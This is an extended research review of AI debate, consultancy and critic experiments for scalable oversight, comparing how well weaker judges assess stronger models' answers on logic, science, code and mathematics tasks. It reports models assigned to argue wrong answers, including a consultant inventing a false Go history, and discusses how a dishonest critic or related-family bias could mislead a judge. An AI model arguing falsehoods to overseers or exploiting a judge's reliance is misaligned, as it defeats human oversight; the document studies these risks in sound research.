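Kenton and colleagues read 24 closed-task debates in which Pro 1.5, their best judge, had reached the wrong verdict. Twelve came from PrOntoQA and twelve from TruthfulQA.

Of the judge's 12 mistakes in the PrOntoQA debates, 11 came from the judge's own logical errors and one from poor debating on the right side. The debater with the right answer had often identified the flaw in its opponent's reasoning, but the judge did not use this. In the hidden-text experiments, by contrast, human judges usually went wrong because the debater with the right answer had quoted the wrong passages. In a logic problem the judge already has all the evidence, and the difficulty is following the argument.

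It is also a problem for the usual argument for debate, which assumes that recognising a flaw is much easier than finding one. On these puzzles, a strong judge missed the flaw even though an equally strong model had found it. The judge may have missed it because it had to answer without first working through the steps, although letting it reason first didn't generally help.

The TruthfulQA errors were more varied. In six of the twelve, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater found a reading that supported the wrong answer. Two came from weak arguments for the correct answer, one from a logical error by the judge, and one from a dispute the judge couldn't settle without looking something up. In the last two, the dishonest debater focused the judge on only part of the question. Half of these errors have more to do with the wording of the questions than with the judge's ability,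 so a stronger judge might make them too.

### The same science questions with and without an explanation

GPQA, whose questions cover biology, chemistry and physics, is the only dataset used in both extractive and closed forms. In the extractive form, the debaters can quote from the expert's explanation.

A judge answering directly sees only the question and the two answers in both forms, so its baseline should be the same, apart from chance. If debate helps more in the extractive form, the extra help must come from what the explanation lets the debaters do. This is a much tighter comparison than one between QuALITY and, say, GSM8KQA, which differ in subject, length and difficulty.

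Giving only the debaters the explanation also makes them far more knowledgeable, because without it they may not know the answer to such hard questions either. It helps the debater with the right answer more, since that debater can quote an expert who agrees with it, while its opponent has to find support in a text written to show the opposite. A real supervisor would seldom see a debate in which both sides have been given the solution.

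The sample is also small for comparing two individual tasks. An accuracy of 75% on 128 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 points. Kenton and colleagues chart each task separately, but they test for significance only within the groups, which combine 384 extractive questions and 640 closed ones. The comparison of the two GPQA tasks is therefore more useful as a template for a larger experiment than as a result.

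### Consultants that argue for the wrong answer

Debate beat consultancy in all three groups of tasks, which Kenton and colleagues present as their first finding. The evidence is less clear for the task with pictures. They call consultancy significantly worse there, but the low p-values their appendix reports for debate against consultancy exclude that task. But a judge can do better than with this kind of consultancy by ignoring the consultant. On the closed tasks, Gemma 7B and Pro 1.5 did better alone than with debate, and better with debate than with consultancy.

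Kenton and colleagues ran every consultancy twice, once for each answer, so the consultant argued for the wrong answer exactly half the time. Zhang and colleagues mention this condition when they cite debate's advantage over consultancy in the three main studies.

One published transcript shows how artificial the arrangement can be. The question is when an artificial intelligence first beat a professional at Go. A coin toss has assigned the wrong answer to Pro 1.5, the consultant, so it claims that this happened in 1996. When the judge asks for the names of the program and the player, Pro 1.5 names Handtalk, a program from the 1990s, but no opponent, and then talks about how poor the records are. The judge rejects the claim. Without the assigned answer, Pro 1.5 would probably not have lied, and would have told an ordinary user about AlphaGo's victories in the 2010s.

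There is still a reason to assign sides. Roger's argument in *Open consultancy* depends on the truth being easier to argue for. If a falsehood can be made equally convincing, a model that wants to mislead can argue for the wrong answer every time. A judge that again accepts 80% of the arguments it hears would then be right 20% of the time, compared with 50% when a coin toss picks the side. In the discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Julian Michael, who helped to introduce consultancy, accepted that open consultancy is in some ways more realistic. But he defended testing the adversarial case, arguing that scalable oversight has to work even when the model isn't trying to help.

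Roger also argued that assigning sides might hurt debate itself on mathematical questions. If the answer depends on a long calculation, a debater can't safely do it in front of the judge, because half the time the result will favour its opponent. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses its side, so it can do the calculation first and then argue for the result. Roger gave open consultancy, after training, a 50% chance of beating debate on GPQA and a 70% chance on QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues did no training, so their results don't settle either prediction.

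### When the strong model chooses its side

To test open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues reused the transcripts in which the consultant was already defending its preferred answer. For "open debate", they reused the existing debates and marked the debater defending the model's preferred answer as the protagonist. Because the debates were the same, the judge's overall accuracy did not change. The marking only separates the questions the strong model got right from those it got wrong.

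Pro 1.5 preferred the right answer on 88% of the extractive questions, 84% of the closed ones and 71% of those with pictures. When it was right, judges were very accurate under open consultancy and slightly less so under open debate. When it was wrong, they did badly under open consultancy and much better under open debate. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were about equally convinced by a consultant whether or not it had chosen the right answer.

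Even so, open consultancy matched or beat debate on overall accuracy. It was ahead on the extractive tasks. On the closed tasks and the one with pictures, the two were about level for the strongest judge, while the weaker judges did better with open consultancy. The reason is that the strong model was usually right. If it is right on a share r of the questions, switching from open consultancy to open debate changes the judge's accuracy by

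change = (1 − r) × (gain on questions the model got wrong) − r × (loss on questions it got right)

On the closed tasks, r is 0.84, so the judge has to gain more than 5 points on the questions the model got wrong for every point the judge loses on those the model got right. It has to gain more than 7 points on the extractive tasks and about 2.4 on the task with pictures.

Suppose two hypothetical judges each review a model's answers to 100 closed questions. The first judge, after open consultancy, accepts 95% of the answers whether they are right or wrong. The second, after open debate, accepts 85% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones.

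| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 84) | 79.8 | 71.4 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 16) | 0.8 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 79.4% |

The second judge catches ten times as many errors as the first but has lower accuracy. It would still be the better choice for training the strong model, because the first judge approves right and wrong answers at the same rate, so training on its approval would not steer the model toward right answers. As models improve, r rises and judges that tend to agree gain an even larger advantage in plain accuracy, although the remaining errors are the ones a supervisor most needs to find.

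The questions that Pro 1.5 got wrong are also likely to be harder than average. Judges were less accurate when a consultant had chosen the wrong answer than when researchers had assigned it, which Kenton and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the questions. Assigned wrong answers are often easy to reject, like the claim about Go, while a strong model's own mistakes are more likely to fool a weaker judge too. Experiments that assign sides at random may therefore overestimate how well judges catch strong models' real errors.

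The first published figures understated the weaker judges' accuracy under open consultancy. Roger pointed out in the forum discussion that these judges would have scored higher by simply trusting the consultant. His comment led the researchers to find a bug that selected transcripts using the weak judge's preferred answer instead of the consultant's. Kenton and colleagues posted corrected charts in July 2024, in which the weaker judges' accuracy under open consultancy was roughly equal to the strong model's own accuracy and higher than the judges' accuracy with debate.

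Roger wasn't troubled that judges failed to spot a consultant's honest mistakes, because he saw open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, not to catch errors in those beliefs. Open consultancy is therefore a hard baseline for debate to beat when the strong model is honest and usually right, but debate has the advantage when the model is wrong.

Open debate still forces one model to disagree with the protagonist, even when the protagonist is obviously right. Kenton and colleagues proposed letting both debaters choose their positions freely, so that they could agree. The critic in *When does debate help a weak judge?* has this freedom at Kenton's suggestion.

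### Rounds, prompts and answer order

The way the researchers set up the debates might explain the poor results on closed tasks, but they tried several changes to the setup and few made a difference.

Cutting debates and consultancies from three rounds to one did not significantly change the judge's accuracy, and neither did letting the second debater see the first one's argument before replying. If rebuttals were helping the judge, both changes should have affected accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call the result of cutting rounds a mildly negative sign, though they think trained debaters might make better use of the extra rounds.

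Replacing the best of four arguments with a single attempt didn't noticeably lower accuracy either. Since researchers use best-of-N as an easier substitute for training, this is another mildly negative sign. But Kenton and colleagues tested a weak version of the method. Khan and colleagues had chosen among up to 32 versions using a model's numerical confidence in each. Kenton and colleagues couldn't get those numbers from Pro 1.5, so they asked it which of the four versions was most persuasive.

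Six worked examples in the judge's prompt brought no consistent improvement. Having the judges reason before answering didn't help either, and Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because a weak judge that works out its own view attends less to the better reasoning in the transcript. If so, letting a weak judge reason longer could make a strong model's help less useful, at least until the judge reasons well enough not to need it.

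Judges often favoured an answer because of its position, first or second, and did so more in debates than under the other protocols. Khan and colleagues corrected for this by showing the judge each debate in both orders. Kenton and colleagues found that randomising the order instead gave the same average accuracy with half as many judgements, though the results were slightly noisier. When the right answer is equally likely to be in either position, a fixed preference for the first answer helps a judge as often as it hurts.

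### Stronger debaters, small gains

Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues repeated the test with five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Pro 1.0, Pro 1.5, and Pro 1.5 choosing the best of four arguments. The debaters wrote only opening arguments, and Pro 1.5 judged 512 pairings spread evenly over the tasks.

They calculated Elo ratings from the results, dividing the difference in ratings by 500, whereas Khan and colleagues divided by 400. A 100-point lead therefore corresponds to a predicted win rate of about 61% with a divisor of 500 and 64% with 400, so ratings from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

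On the extractive tasks, higher-rated debaters made the judge more accurate. On the closed tasks, the debaters' ratings were closer together, and the judge's accuracy varied less between debaters. Kenton and colleagues' explanation is that a judge that can't read the article depends on the debaters for information, while a judge that can see the whole question can rely on its own opinion.

All five debaters did better when arguing for the right answer. This advantage seemed to grow slightly with the debater's rating on the extractive tasks, but showed no clear trend on the closed tasks. A growing advantage would allow debate to keep working as models improve, but Kenton and colleagues conclude that the earlier finding may not carry over reliably to tasks other than QuALITY.

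This experiment also provides little evidence about weak judges, because Pro 1.5 was at least as capable as every debater it judged. The researchers repeated it with Pro 1.0 as judge and got broadly similar results, although Gemma 7B's arguments did relatively better. Both Gemini judges gave GPT-3.5 a lower rating than its general ability would suggest. Kenton and colleagues speculate that judges prefer arguments written by models from their own family, in which case the ratings partly measure whether the debater and judge belong to the same family.

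### Untrained debaters and judges

The models in these tests had only received instructions. The theoretical case for debate concerns two models trained against each other, with the judge's verdicts as the reward, until neither can improve its results by changing its strategy. Kenton and colleagues treat their experiment as a first check before such training.

The debaters' ordinary training also rewarded honesty, which may have made them bad at lying. The Go consultant, for instance, couldn't invent a name for the professional it claimed had lost. A model trained to win debates could argue much better for wrong answers, but its honest opponent would improve too, so it isn't clear whether training would make the judge more or less accurate.

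The judges may also have been poorly prepared, since their training probably favoured answering questions over judging debates. Kenton and colleagues thought modest training in judging debates might be enough to put debate ahead. A commenter in the forum discussion had a similar intuition that a person with enough training as a judge should do better listening to two much cleverer people argue about a technical subject than thinking about it alone.

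The PrOntoQA errors are a reason for doubt, because training a judge to weigh arguments may not teach it to follow a chain of logic. Arnesen and colleagues trained a judge on human verdicts the same year, and it became much less gullible, but all their debates were about QuALITY stories hidden from the judge.

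## What one critic adds for a weaker judge in code, logic and mathematics

In the 2024 debates run by Kenton and colleagues, one debater always had to argue for a wrong answer, and judges that could see all the evidence gained little from the debate. Elasky and colleagues dropped that requirement and used proposer-critic debate, in which a second copy of the answer model acts as a critic and is free to agree. In three of five pairings, the weaker judge became much better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. It did not improve in the other two, even though one of them had almost the same gap in solve rate between judge and answer model as a pairing in which the critic helped.

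### Five pairings on two tasks

Elasky and colleagues used 976 competition programming problems from CodeContests+ and counted a solution as correct if it passed a set of hidden tests. The logic puzzles are the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. An answer with even one wrong cell is counted as wrong.

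The judge always sees the problem and the proposed solution, and in the simplest format it sees nothing else. In consultancy, the answer model also defends its solution over two rounds. In the "one critique" format, the judge also reads the critic's verdict and reasons. Full debate adds two rounds of speeches from both sides. Except in the Gemini consultancies, the solution is the same in every format, so any difference in results comes from what else the judge reads.

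The table shows the change in macro-F1, in points, from consultancy to full debate, with 95% intervals. The numbers in the Qwen and gpt-oss model names are parameter counts in billions.

| Task | Answer model and critic | Judge | Solve rates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
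| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |

The two results near zero make a gain of more than 3 to 5 points from debate unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. The puzzle results are much less precise than the code results because there are only 120 puzzles.

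Where debate helped, it mainly led judges to accept fewer wrong solutions. With the larger Qwen pair, wrongly accepted solutions fell from 16.0% of all solutions under consultancy to 8.7% under debate. They fell from 18.3% to 8.3% with Gemini and from 27.7% to 18.5% with Opus. The share of solutions wrongly rejected barely changed. This matters for training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for a mistake, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

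### Which gap sorts the pairings

On the programming problems, the larger Qwen model's solve rate is 8.5 points higher than its judge's, and gpt-oss-120B's is 8.7 points higher than its judge's. Debate added 14 points in one case and almost nothing in the other. The smaller Qwen pair has a wider gap, 13.2 points, and also gained nothing. The gap in solve rates therefore can't explain which judges benefit from debate, at least on code.

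Another possible explanation is that models are often better at checking solutions than at solving problems, which is one reason to expect a critic to be useful. Elasky and colleagues found this advantage in all five pairings, including the two that gained nothing. The models solved 60–74% of the problems but classified 76–91% of the solutions correctly.

What did sort the pairings was how well the critic classified solutions compared with the judge working alone. Elasky and colleagues report how often each critic was right and wrong, which is enough to calculate its macro-F1. The scores for judges alone are from their forum post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*

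| Pairing | Critic | Judge alone | Critic's lead (points) | Gain from one critique (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 122B / 35B, code | 0.856 | 0.661 | +19.5 | +18.5 |
| Gemini, puzzles | 0.898 | 0.719 | +17.9 | +17.7 |
| Opus, puzzles | 0.741 | 0.621 | +12.0 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss, code | 0.731 | 0.789 | −5.8 | −1.6 |
| Qwen 35B / 4B, code | 0.735 | 0.729 | +0.6 | +2.3 |

The last two columns are similar because the judges ended up about as accurate as their critics. In the three pairings that improved, the judge's score after reading the critic was within about 3 points of the critic's own. A judge that copied the critic's verdict would gain exactly the critic's lead. The match is therefore evidence that judges adopt a good critic's verdicts, but weaker evidence about whether the arguments helped them. A developer who trusted the critic could use its verdict without a judge.

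There were also only five pairings. A measure unrelated to debate would have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successful pairings above the other two, and Elasky and colleagues considered several measures, which makes a chance match more likely. They describe the critic's lead as a hypothesis that fits their experiments, not an established law.

### Whether judges check what the critic claims

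Elasky and colleagues add a second condition, that the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. One of their examples is a programming problem that asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The proposed program rejects s as impossible only if s is smaller than n. But the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when all the other nodes are attached directly to the root. For three nodes that is 5, so the program wrongly accepts a total of 3.

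Without a critic, the judge tried the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, found no fault and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge only had to check that one claim instead of solving the whole problem. It derived the minimum itself, tried three nodes with a total of 3, and rejected the program.

The gpt-oss judge failed at a simpler task. A program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right output was 1. The critic named this input, though it misstated what the program would print. The judge drew up a table in which it wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for 0, and it accepted the program with a stated confidence of 99%.

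Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review the judges' reasoning to measure how common such behaviour was. The table shows how often judges did their own checking when their verdict was correct.

| Pairing | Solution alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 122B / 35B, code | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini, puzzles | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus, puzzles | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
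| gpt-oss, code | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen 35B / 4B, code | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The two judges that gained nothing from a critic checked much less with one than without. The drop for gpt-oss is far too large to be sampling error, but no human has yet checked the reviewer's labels. These pairings also can't show whether the reduced checking prevented a gain, because the same two judges had critics with no useful lead and would have gained little even if they had checked everything.

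The forum post also reports that the successful judges did worse when the critic was wrong. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The drop was 0.34 for gpt-oss and 0.25 for the smaller Qwen pair. Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of the judges' behaviour is probably "rubber stamping", despite instructions to verify the solution independently.

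This can happen even with a judge that checks 97% of the time, because the checking rates cover only correct verdicts and a judge can appear to check while following the critic's lead. Questions that mislead a critic are also likely to be harder for the judge. Still, a judge that always copied the critic would score 0 when the critic was wrong, so this judge did some reasoning of its own.

### A stronger judge and a simpler prompt

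The most direct way to test the capability gap is to change only the judge and keep the problems, solutions and speeches the same. Elasky and colleagues did this with the larger Qwen pair, replacing the 35B judge with the 122B model that had written the solutions and critiques. They also tried both judges with a shorter prompt.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
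| 35B, original prompt | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 |
| 35B, simpler prompt | 0.774 | 0.847 | +7.3 |
| 122B, original prompt | 0.805 | 0.837 | +3.3 |
| 122B, simpler prompt | 0.820 | 0.839 | +1.9 (not significant) |

With the original prompt, closing the gap cut the benefit of debate from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge did better without a critic while the debate scores hardly changed.

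Khan and colleagues found the opposite with stories hidden from the judge, where stronger judges gained more from debate. This makes sense because a more capable judge can find many of the bugs in a program it can see but still can't work out the plot of a story it hasn't read.

The judge's prompt mattered nearly as much as the choice of judge. The original prompt told the judge to trace an example, to treat the answer model's defence as biased, to find a specific failing input before rejecting a solution, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. Elasky and colleagues suspected that these instructions led judges to invent faults. In one debate, the answer model and the critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the judge rejected it for a bug that the preceding line of code prevented.

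Removing the instructions raised the 35B judge's consultancy score by 8 points and its debate score by 1. About half of the original 14-point gain therefore came from instructions that lowered the consultancy baseline. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the better estimate for this pair. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, so those gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points could be inflated too.

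A simpler prompt, however, lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format, from 0.787 to 0.732 in debate, partly because the judge gave more verdicts that the software couldn't read. Debate still offered the judge no significant advantage.

The critic also helped when the judge was the same model. One critique raised the 122B judge's score by 4.6 points with the original prompt and 5.7 with the simpler one, and both gains were statistically significant. A critic can therefore be better than the judge at classifying solutions, by enough to help, without being a more capable model. It may be enough for a model to examine the solution separately before the judge decides.

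### More text is not enough

Debate gives the judge more to read than consultancy does, and the models do more work to produce it. To test whether the extra text and work explained the gains, Elasky and colleagues had two consultants each write and defend a solution to the same programming problem, and the judge assessed both. With the larger Qwen pair, macro-F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.717, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24). With the smaller pair, it fell from 0.694 to 0.638 (p = 0.003).

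This comparison is imperfect because the second consultant never examined the first one's solution. A closer comparison would let the judge assess the same solution several times, or use the weak judge's own model as the critic. But other evidence also counts against extra computation as the explanation. With the larger Qwen pair, one critique and a verdict took about 31,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) per problem, while consultancy took about 38,000 and did much worse.

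Debate speeches after the first critique brought no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict after one critique as after a full debate in 94–99% of cases. With the smaller Qwen pair, the extra speeches changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, but macro-F1 did not improve.

When a commenter on the post asked what counted as a rebuttal, Elasky explained that the critic had read the solution before writing its first assessment, so that assessment is itself a reply. "Rebuttals add nothing" therefore means that one reply was enough for these judges. It doesn't show whether they would have done as well with two independently written opening statements, or whether rebuttals help during training.

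### Mathematics and the choice of baseline

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics to *When does debate help a weak judge?* They combined three sets of olympiad-style problems whose final answers a program can grade. Unlike the puzzles, the mathematics problems used the same three model pairings as the programming problems, so the task can change while the models stay the same.

| Pairing | Solution alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
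|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen 35B / 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate added 15.5, 6.4 and 3.4 points over consultancy in the three pairings. Elasky and colleagues count the first two as successes, bringing the total to five of eight combinations of models and task in which debate helped. gpt-oss gained nothing from debate on code but seemed to benefit on mathematics.

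Consultancy made all three judges 7 to 11 points worse than they were with the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues read transcripts and found that the consultant had persuaded judges to accept wrong solutions. Compared with the solution alone, full debate added 4.9 points for the larger Qwen pair, made no difference for gpt-oss and subtracted 5.0 points for the smaller Qwen pair. Debate appeared to help with gpt-oss only because it was compared with consultancy, which had made the judge worse.

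With this baseline, the results on the two tasks are more consistent. The larger Qwen pair gained from debate on both, while the other two pairs showed no clear gain on either, which suggests that something about the models matters regardless of the task. But the task also affects the size of the benefit, since the larger Qwen pair gained about 17 points on code and 5 on mathematics.

Mathematics may also be a poor test of a critic. An earlier version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* reported pilot debates in which models reached correct final answers through nonsensical reasoning, even on recent olympiad problems they were unlikely to have seen in training. A critic that rejects such a solution because it found a real error is then marked wrong, since the final answer matches the key. Elasky and colleagues therefore left mathematics out of that version and suggested grading each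 step instead. The June results still depend on final answers.

### Is there a threshold for judges?

Elasky and colleagues write in the post that debate helps once the judge is above a capability threshold, but in the paper they write that raw judge capability does not predict which pairings benefit. They introduced the threshold wording after feedback that their first summary had undersold the results.

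No single solve rate works across tasks as the threshold for benefiting from debate. Gemini 3 Flash solves only 12.5% of the puzzles and benefited, while gpt-oss-20B solves 59% of the programming problems and did not. In the June version of the post, the threshold can vary by task, and any threshold between 59.0% and 65.2% would fit the code results. But with only three judges, it is easy to find a threshold that fits.

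The results fit a threshold in the ability to judge solutions even less well. On code, gpt-oss-20B was the best of the three judges when working alone, yet it gained nothing from its critic. This was probably because the critic was worse than the judge, not because the judge was too weak to use a good critique. Qwen3-4B is more likely to be below a threshold, since it often made elementary arithmetic mistakes when it tried to check things. But its critic was barely better than it was at classifying solutions. Finding a lower limit would require testing a judge like this with a much better critic.

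Earlier experiments by the same researchers, Elasky and Nakasako, seem at first to support a threshold. The experiments, described in a February 2026 forum post, paired GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-4B as judge. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and won in one. Judges generally did as well or better when they saw only the proposed solutions.

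But half of those conditions used two answer models, each defending its own solution, and this format caused some of the worst results. When both GPT-5-mini programs were wrong, the judge's verdicts were right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after two consultancies. Elasky and Nakasako thought the exchange of arguments led the judge to assume that one of the two programs must be right. The later experiments avoid this by having only one proposed solution.

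Faulty answer keys may also have contributed. The programming problems came from a cleaned-up version of BigCodeBench, and the judge accepted 90% of the solutions marked wrong in the debates with two GPT-5-mini programs. Elasky and Nakasako blamed this on gullible judges, but Elasky and colleagues later attributed it to errors in the tests and problem descriptions. One problem asked for a series of all the days from a start date to an end date, inclusive. From 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the test required nine. Two programs returned ten, the judge accepted them, and the scoring counted this as the judge's mistake. In a later review, Elasky and colleagues found possible faults in 646 of the 1,140 problems in the original BigCodeBench.

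The February and May studies differ in their models, tasks, formats and measures. Weak judges could explain why results changed from mostly negative to mostly positive, but so could any of the other differences.

### A critic with no reason to mislead

One of Julian Michael's two objections in the forum discussion concerned the measure. Consultancy makes judges accept more solutions, and macro-F1 penalises a judge that gives the same verdict too often. If half the solutions are right, a judge that accepts half of them at random gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that accepts 90% at random gets about 0.40, although neither can tell right from wrong.

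Elasky replied by calculating what judges would score if they guessed at random but kept the acceptance rates of the larger Qwen pair on code. They would score 0.498 under debate and 0.487 under consultancy, so the difference in acceptance rates explains only about 1 of the 14 points. He also found that all five gains remained significant in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. Random guessing scores 50% on this measure however often the judge accepts.

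The size of the gains still depends on the measure. On mathematics, the larger Qwen pair gained 15.5 points in macro-F1, 6.3 in balanced accuracy and 2.5 in plain accuracy. On code, it gained 14.0, 14.3 and 7.6 points respectively. Plain accuracy rose less mainly because most of the solutions were right, so better detection of wrong ones affected fewer verdicts.

Michael also objected that a critic free to agree isn't really an opponent. He called the arrangement a "scaffolded grader", meaning a more elaborate way of getting a model to mark an answer. Elasky accepted that the debates were not adversarial. He said the researchers planned to train models both in this format and in one where one side's win is the other's loss. In the planned cooperative version, the models would earn or lose reward when they disagreed, and both would lose reward if they agreed on a wrong solution.

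The objection is serious for oversight of models that might try to mislead their supervisors. The critic in these experiments was told to assess the solution fairly and had no incentive to do otherwise, so its lead over the judge measures how good its verdicts are when it reports them honestly. If the judge mostly adopts those verdicts, a dishonest critic could mislead it as effectively as an honest one helps it. The results therefore show that a weaker judge can benefit from a stronger model's honest second opinion, but not that it could tell when that opinion was dishonest.

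### Judges and critics from the same family

In every pairing, the judge comes from the same company as the answer model and critic. A commenter pointed out that this could distort the results in either direction. A judge might follow arguments from a related model more easily, which would make debate look better. But related models might also miss the same errors, so a critic from another family could raise objections that a related critic would not. Elasky and colleagues thought shared errors were more likely and promised tests across families. The June version of the post still contains only same-family pairings.

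Some evidence that related models favour each other comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They first needed a measure of similarity that didn't simply reward two models for both being accurate. On questions with two options, it works like this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated. They will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. For questions with more options, two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. The measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

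Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam-style questions, without showing them the answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the same questions and the Llama model 51%. Goel and colleagues still found the relationship for every judge after controlling for the judged models' accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

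These results are correlations, because nobody knows how to make a model's errors less similar to another's without also changing its abilities. The similarity scores come from multiple-choice questions, and none of the judges read a critique or a debate. But accepting a related model's mistakes is the kind of error Elasky and colleagues found most often in their judges.

Using related models could affect the results in two opposite ways. If a related judge accepts more wrong solutions when working alone, there are more mistakes for the critic to catch. But the critic is a copy of the model that wrote the solution, so it may miss many of the same mistakes. The critics wrongly accepted 7–20% of all solutions. In 85–100% of the cases reviewed, the critic had adopted the answer model's way of looking at the problem instead of questioning it. The two may share a blind spot, or a plausible solution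 may have swayed the critic. Changing only the critic's family, while keeping the judge and the solutions the same, would help distinguish these explanations.

A critic from another company might not add much independence either. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two sets of difficult questions and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

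## Critics smaller than the model whose answers they criticise

In the proposer-critic debates run by Elasky and colleagues, the critic was a copy of the answer model, and only the judge was weaker. A developer may not want to rely on a copy, since it may miss the same errors as the answer model or mislead for the same reasons. An older, smaller model might be easier to trust, if it could criticise answers well enough.

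How good a small critic has to be depends on what its critique is for. It may only have to find an error, or it may have to explain the error well enough for a judge to reject the answer. Its comments may also go back to the answer model, which then tries to repair the answer. Suppose an answer model claims that a 20% price rise followed by a 20% cut leaves the price unchanged. The comment "check what the second 20% applies to" is little help to a judge who can't do the calculation, because it doesn't state that the answer is wrong. But it may be enough for the answer model to correct itself.

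### Noticing a flaw and stating it

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to criticise summaries. Each summary answered a question about one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. In one example, the summary gave the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game, Minecraft. The researchers trained each model simultaneously to write summaries, say whether a summary had a flaw, write critiques, judge whether a critique was valid, and revise summaries.

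The experiment used five base models of different ability. Parameter counts weren't a fair way to compare these models, so the researchers ranked them by how well each predicted human-written examples after training. In the main comparison, each model criticised its own summaries, so the critic and the answer model improved together. A more capable model writes better critiques, but its answers are also harder to criticise because they are more convincing, and presumably because their flaws are fewer and subtler. On summaries, the improvement in critiquing outweighed the added difficulty, and larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own work. Four artificial tasks, including adding six-digit numbers, gave similar but less consistent results.

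If the answer model improves while the small critic stays the same, only the second effect remains, and the critiques should become less helpful.

Human labellers found about 50% more flaws when they could read the model's critiques, and in summaries that other people had written to be misleading, they found the planted flaw 50% more often. But finding more flaws doesn't necessarily make verdicts more accurate. The critic had to produce a critique even when the summary was perfect, so a judge who rejected every criticised summary would have rejected them all.

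Saunders and colleagues also asked whether models can state the flaws they notice. When a model answers "yes" or "no" to the question of whether a summary is flawed, it assigns a probability to each word, which gives a score:

flaw score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If this score separates flawed summaries from sound ones, but the model's written critiques don't point to the flaws, the model has information that its critiques leave out. The researchers compared the two abilities across model sizes and found no clear trend towards a smaller gap in larger models. They concluded that even large models may have information about flaws that they can't or don't express in critiques. Some of the gap may arise because a model can guess from the difficulty of the question that an answer is flawed, without having found any particular flaw.

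OpenAI later trained critics for computer code with reinforcement learning from human feedback. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reports that, on code with naturally occurring model errors, evaluators preferred the critics' comments to human-written ones in 63% of cases, and the critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. But they sometimes invented bugs, which could mislead reviewers. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer. Because these experiments compared critics with human reviewers, they show that a critic can outperform the person it assists, but not how much weaker than the answer model a critic can be and still be useful.

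### A small critic and a second attempt

In several studies from 2026, researchers return the critique to the answer model instead of giving it to a judge. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that this is easier for a weak supervisor, because the critic only has to suggest a useful direction, such as checking a boundary case, and doesn't have to solve the problem or give a verdict.

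In the first experiments, the answer model writes an answer, a smaller model from the same family criticises it, and the answer model revises it. The table compares the answer model alone with the revised answers. The model gets one attempt at each question under pass@1 and sixteen under pass@16, where a question counts as solved if any attempt is right.

| Task | Answer model / critic | pass@1 | pass@16 |
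|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Phi-4 14B / 3.8B | 50.51% → 51.99% | 83.84% → 90.40% |
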